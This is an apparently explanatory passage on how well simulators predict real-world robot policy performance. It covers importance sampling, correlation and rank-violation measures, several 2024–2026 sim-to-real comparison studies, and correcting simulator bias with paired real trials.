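This method is called importance sampling. For example, suppose one drive in 10,000 involves a towed vehicle at an odd angle, and a car fails in 20% of those drives and never in others, so its true failure rate is 0.002%. Testers who sample ordinary drives would see one failure per 50,000 on average. If they put the towed vehicle in half of 1,000 simulated drives, they should see about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.002%, with a standard error of about a tenth of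 that. Ordinary sampling would need about 5.6 million drives for the same precision.

The unweighted failure rate in this test is 10%, which is 5,000 times the rate in use. A score on deliberately hard scenarios therefore estimates how often a robot will fail only if the testers know how often each kind of scenario occurs and weight the results accordingly. Testers can still use unweighted scores to compare robots.

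An importance sampling estimate is only as accurate as the values of p(x). If towed vehicles at odd angles are ten times as common as p(x) implies, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. Badithela and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of earlier work that used importance sampling to test a self-driving policy in simulation, because the real distribution of environments is hard to model.

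The ordinary drives in the example also provide very little evidence. Each has a weight of about 2, so one failure among them would raise the estimate from 0.002% to about 0.2%. Even with no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/500 = 0.6% on the failure rate in ordinary drives. The 0.002% estimate is believable only with other evidence, such as millions of miles on the road, that failures in ordinary traffic are extremely rare.

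### Two measures of agreement

Most of these methods need more trials than a laboratory can run on hardware, so a simulator's agreement with reality matters. Researchers usually measure it by running several policies in both. Let x_i be the real success rate of policy i, y_i its simulated success rate, and x̄ and ȳ the averages across policies. The Pearson correlation,

r = Σ_i (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ)/√(Σ_i (x_i − x̄)² × Σ_i (y_i − ȳ)²),

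is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and near 0 when there is no linear relationship.

*SimFoundry* (2026), which builds simulated scenes automatically, also reports the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), because correlation doesn't directly measure whether simulation preserves the policies' order. For each pair of policies, let V_ij be the difference |x_i − x_j| between their real scores if simulation puts them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. For N policies,

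MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j V_ij.

Lower is better. Take three policies:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 45% |

The correlation is 0.88. Simulation puts B and C in the wrong order, and their real scores differ by 0.10. The largest violation is therefore 0 for A and 0.10 for both B and C, which gives an MMRV of 0.20/3, or about 0.07. If A's and C's simulated scores were swapped, the MMRV would rise to 0.23, because simulation would then rank the worst policy first, which is a larger error.

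Neither measure shows whether the simulated success rates are right. If every simulated score were exactly 20 points too low, the correlation would be 1 and the MMRV 0. *DREAM* (2026) found a smaller gap when it compared three policies on each of two tasks. Simulation ranked the policies correctly on both tasks (MMRV 0), with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in all but one case. With only three policies, however, a random ranking would be correct one time in six on a given task.

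### What the comparisons have found

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), an influential early comparison, introduced the simulated test suite SIMPLER. SIMPLER tests policies trained on real data, such as RT-1 and Octo, in simulated copies of two common robot setups, whereas earlier researchers had often trained policies in simulation and tested them on real robots. The published version reports a strong correlation between simulated and real performance across more than 1,500 paired evaluations on two robots and eight families of tasks. According to SIMPLER's website, the simulations also predicted how policies would respond to some new shifts, such as a change in the robot arm's texture.

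#### RoboLab and RoboArena

The evidence that RoboLab agrees with RoboArena comes from four policies: π0.5, π0-FAST, π0 and PaliGemma. Each policy attempted each of RoboLab's 120 tasks ten times. Yang and colleagues found that the success rates put the policies in the same order as RoboArena's Elo scores, so the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of scores, was 1.00. The Pearson correlation was 0.68. Yang and colleagues consider the Spearman figure more useful because Elo scores and success rates are on different scales.

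Four policies can be ranked in 24 orders, so two rankings would match perfectly by chance about 4% of the time. The match is therefore good evidence of some agreement, but it doesn't show that RoboLab can separate similar policies. The top two were 12.5 percentage points apart. The lowest two, π0 and PaliGemma, succeeded in 5.0% and 3.4% of episodes, a difference of just under two standard errors even with 1,200 episodes each.

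The leaderboard now has 21 policies, and the best succeeds in 86.0% of episodes, far above the range in the published comparison. NVIDIA doesn't give an updated correlation there.

*RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight policies in a learned world model instead of RoboArena's physical scenes, and compared their scores with RoboArena's leaderboard. The world model started from the same first images as the physical scenes, and GPT-4o scored the results. The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard. Agreement improved as the researchers added more varied scenes and tasks. The comparison took 100 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

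#### Genie Sim

*Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) covers more kinds of robot and task, but does not compare competing policies. It matches real and simulated tests for 22 combinations of robot and task, with four robot configurations and 16 tasks, including folding clothes and sorting fruit. The simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.969 and a mean absolute error of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each score is the average share of a task's stages that the robot completed, and most scores come from 30 to 100 episodes in each setting.

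Each combination has one policy, usually a version of π0.5 trained for that task on real data. The correlation therefore shows that tasks which are hard in reality are also hard in Genie Sim. It doesn't test whether the better of two policies for the same task would also score higher in simulation, which is necessary for a leaderboard.

The study also tested whether it helps to measure a robot's friction and other physical properties and fit the simulator to them. Across 14 of the combinations, this reduced the mean absolute error from 0.055 to 0.044. Eight improved, five stayed the same and one got worse. The fitted values didn't always work in another physics engine. Settings fitted in MuJoCo for picking up a sponge increased the position error in PhysX from 26 to 525 millimetres, and the simulated robot failed to lift the sponge until the researchers adjusted PhysX's own contact settings.

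### Why close policies are harder

A high correlation between simulated and real success rates can come mostly from large, easily predicted differences between policies. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 10%, 80% and 85%, and simulated rates of 10%, 85% and 75%. The correlation is 0.98, even though the best policy in simulation is not the best in reality. Nearly all of the correlation comes from the very weak policy, which a developer has probably already rejected. The developer needs to know which of the other two to use.

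The Genie Sim scores contain errors of this kind between tasks. The Arx X5 robot scored higher at recognising sizes than at folding clothes in reality (0.77 against 0.72), but much lower in simulation (0.66 against 0.80). The overall correlation is still 0.97 because real scores range widely, from 0.24 to 1.00.

The choice of policies and tasks can also spread the scores out. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations for four types of policy on four tasks, but included partly trained versions, which usually perform worse than finished ones. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 after pooling four policies, three tasks and several levels of generalization. Differences in task difficulty can account for part of a pooled correlation, so a simulator could achieve a high correlation without correctly ranking the policies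 on any one task.

#### One choice between two policies

Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026), in *YUBI-Real2Sim*, tested whether developers can use simulation to choose the better of two policies. For each of three tasks, they ran two policies in three real scenes and in simulated copies reconstructed from video. Each policy had 20 real trials and 80 simulated ones per scene. In eight of the nine comparisons, the policy that did better in reality also did better in simulation.

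The exception was a pair of policies with similar real success rates on a cup-moving task. They succeeded in 40% and 35% of real trials, a difference of one trial in 20, but in 37.5% and 73.75% of simulated trials. The real trials can't establish which policy is better. However, the 95% Wilson interval for the second policy's 7 real successes in 20 reaches only about 57%, so its simulated rate is almost certainly too high.

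One of the eight agreements was also narrow, with 15 simulated successes against 14. If the nine comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for 8 correct out of 9 would run from about 57% to 98%. The simulated success rates differed from the real ones by 31 percentage points on average.

Small real samples limit how well any simulator can do on such a test. Suppose two policies have true success rates of 60% and 50%, and each gets 20 real trials. The worse policy will come out ahead about 21% of the time, and they will tie about 10% of the time. Even a perfect simulator with unlimited runs would fail to match the real ranking in about three comparisons out of ten, counting ties. Researchers should run more real trials when policies have similar success rates, or count such pairs as unresolved.

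### Whether agreement survives a shift

Many comparisons between simulated and real results use familiar conditions. *Interactive World Simulator* took its 20 starting arrangements for each task from the simulator's own training distribution, so its strong correlations don't show that the simulator predicts real results in out-of-distribution scenarios.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) directly tested whether simulated and real results agree under shift. The researchers ran five policies (three from the π0 family and two versions of GR00T) on up to nine tabletop tasks in three simulators and on a real robot. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the policies' simulated and real rankings separately for each of four kinds of shift.

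| Simulator | Image quality and lighting | Object layout | Instruction wording | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real-robot ranking perfectly when instructions changed, but had no correlation with it under visual changes. Under visual changes, GR00T N1.7 came first on the real robot and fourth in VLA-Arena, while π0-FAST came last on the real robot and second in VLA-Arena. An average agreement of 0.575 doesn't show this difference. SIMPLER had agreed strongly with real-robot results in earlier tests, but its agreement averaged only 0.40 with these newer policies and a different set of tasks, so strong agreement in one study doesn't guarantee it in another.

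These figures are uncertain. Each policy had five real trials per task for each type of change, or about 45 per type of change across nine tasks. If a policy's true success rate is near 50%, the 95% interval is roughly 14 points either side. With only five policies, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of 0.70 or more about 12% of the time. The tables don't include an unchanged condition, so the results show that agreement varies by type of change, but not how much each change reduces it.

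A simulator used to measure generalization gaps also needs to reproduce which changes hurt a real robot's performance most. On the real robot, new objects hurt performance most on average, followed by new layouts, new instructions and visual changes. REALM reproduced this order. In VLA-Arena, new layouts hurt performance far more than new objects did, so a developer who relied on it might have worked on the wrong weakness.

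Training the policies briefly in REALM raised its average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best overall results. With twenty, the pattern of weaknesses matched reality less well than with no extra training, probably because the policies had begun to memorize the simulated tasks.

#### Can image quality give a warning?

Nishizawa and colleagues deliberately damaged their reconstructions to test whether developers could tell from the pictures alone when a simulated ranking was unreliable. Cutting a hole in the ceiling reduced the number of comparisons in agreement from eight to seven. Although the robots were working on a table, the wide-angle cameras on their wrists could see the ceiling. Rebuilding the scenes from only the forward camera view, with a random 30% of the images missing, reduced the number to six.

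Standard image-quality scores didn't reliably identify the bad rankings. The best score classified 32 of 45 cases correctly, while assuming that every ranking was right would have classified 35 correctly. High image quality therefore isn't enough to show that a simulator ranks policies correctly, and some real trials are still necessary.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Those real trials can also correct the simulator's average error. Badithela and colleagues developed a method called SureSim, which combines many simulated runs with a few paired ones, where the policy attempts the same scenario in reality and in simulation. Let Y_i be the real score in paired scenario i and f_i the simulated score there, with n pairs. Let f_j be the simulated score in each of N extra scenarios. In the simpler of two versions, the estimated real score is

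(1/N) Σ_j f_j + (1/n) Σ_i (Y_i − f_i).

The corrected estimate is the simulated average plus the average amount by which real scores differ from simulated ones. In one experiment, the average simulated score was 0.174 in the extra scenarios and 0.188 in the paired scenarios, where the average real score was 0.246. The corrected estimate is therefore 0.174 + (0.246 − 0.188) = 0.232.

The simulator can be wrong by any amount, since the paired trials measure its bias. But the scenarios for both the paired and extra runs must be independent random draws from the conditions the developer cares about, and every score must lie within known limits, such as 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, the method gives a valid confidence interval even with few real trials.

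#### How many real trials it saved

Whether the method saves real trials depends on how well simulation predicts individual results. With a very large number of simulated runs, the variance of the estimate is about Var(Y − f)/n, where Y is the real score, f is the simulated score and n is the number of real trials. The variance with real trials alone is Var(Y)/n, so the simulated runs help only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do.

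Badithela and colleagues tested this with a Franka arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They measured how well one policy, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, handled the other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval was 0.160 wide, compared with 0.187 for real trials alone. The method saved over 25% of the real trials needed to get the narrower interval without simulation. For a version of π0 fine-tuned on seven objects, it saved over 20%.

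The saving disappeared without the hardest of π0's four starting positions. The policy then averaged a score of 0.98, and the correlation between paired real and simulated scores was about −0.05. The real scores had a variance of only 0.014, while the differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029, so adding simulation would have made the estimate less precise. This seriously limits the method's use for mature robots, because a policy that nearly always succeeds has few failures for simulation to predict.

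The experiments also didn't fully meet the method's assumptions. The paired trials used the 120 real objects, but the extra simulated objects came from a separate digital library because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models existed. The researchers removed library objects with no counterpart among the real ones, but the guarantee holds only to the extent that the two collections represent the same distribution.

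When a benchmark tests robots under a distribution shift, the paired trials have to take place under the same shift. Suppose a simulator's average success rate is 3 percentage points too low with familiar objects and 10 points too low with new ones. If the simulated success rate with new objects is 40%, applying the correction measured on familiar objects gives 43%, while the true rate is 50%. The confidence interval around 43% could be narrow and still exclude the true rate.
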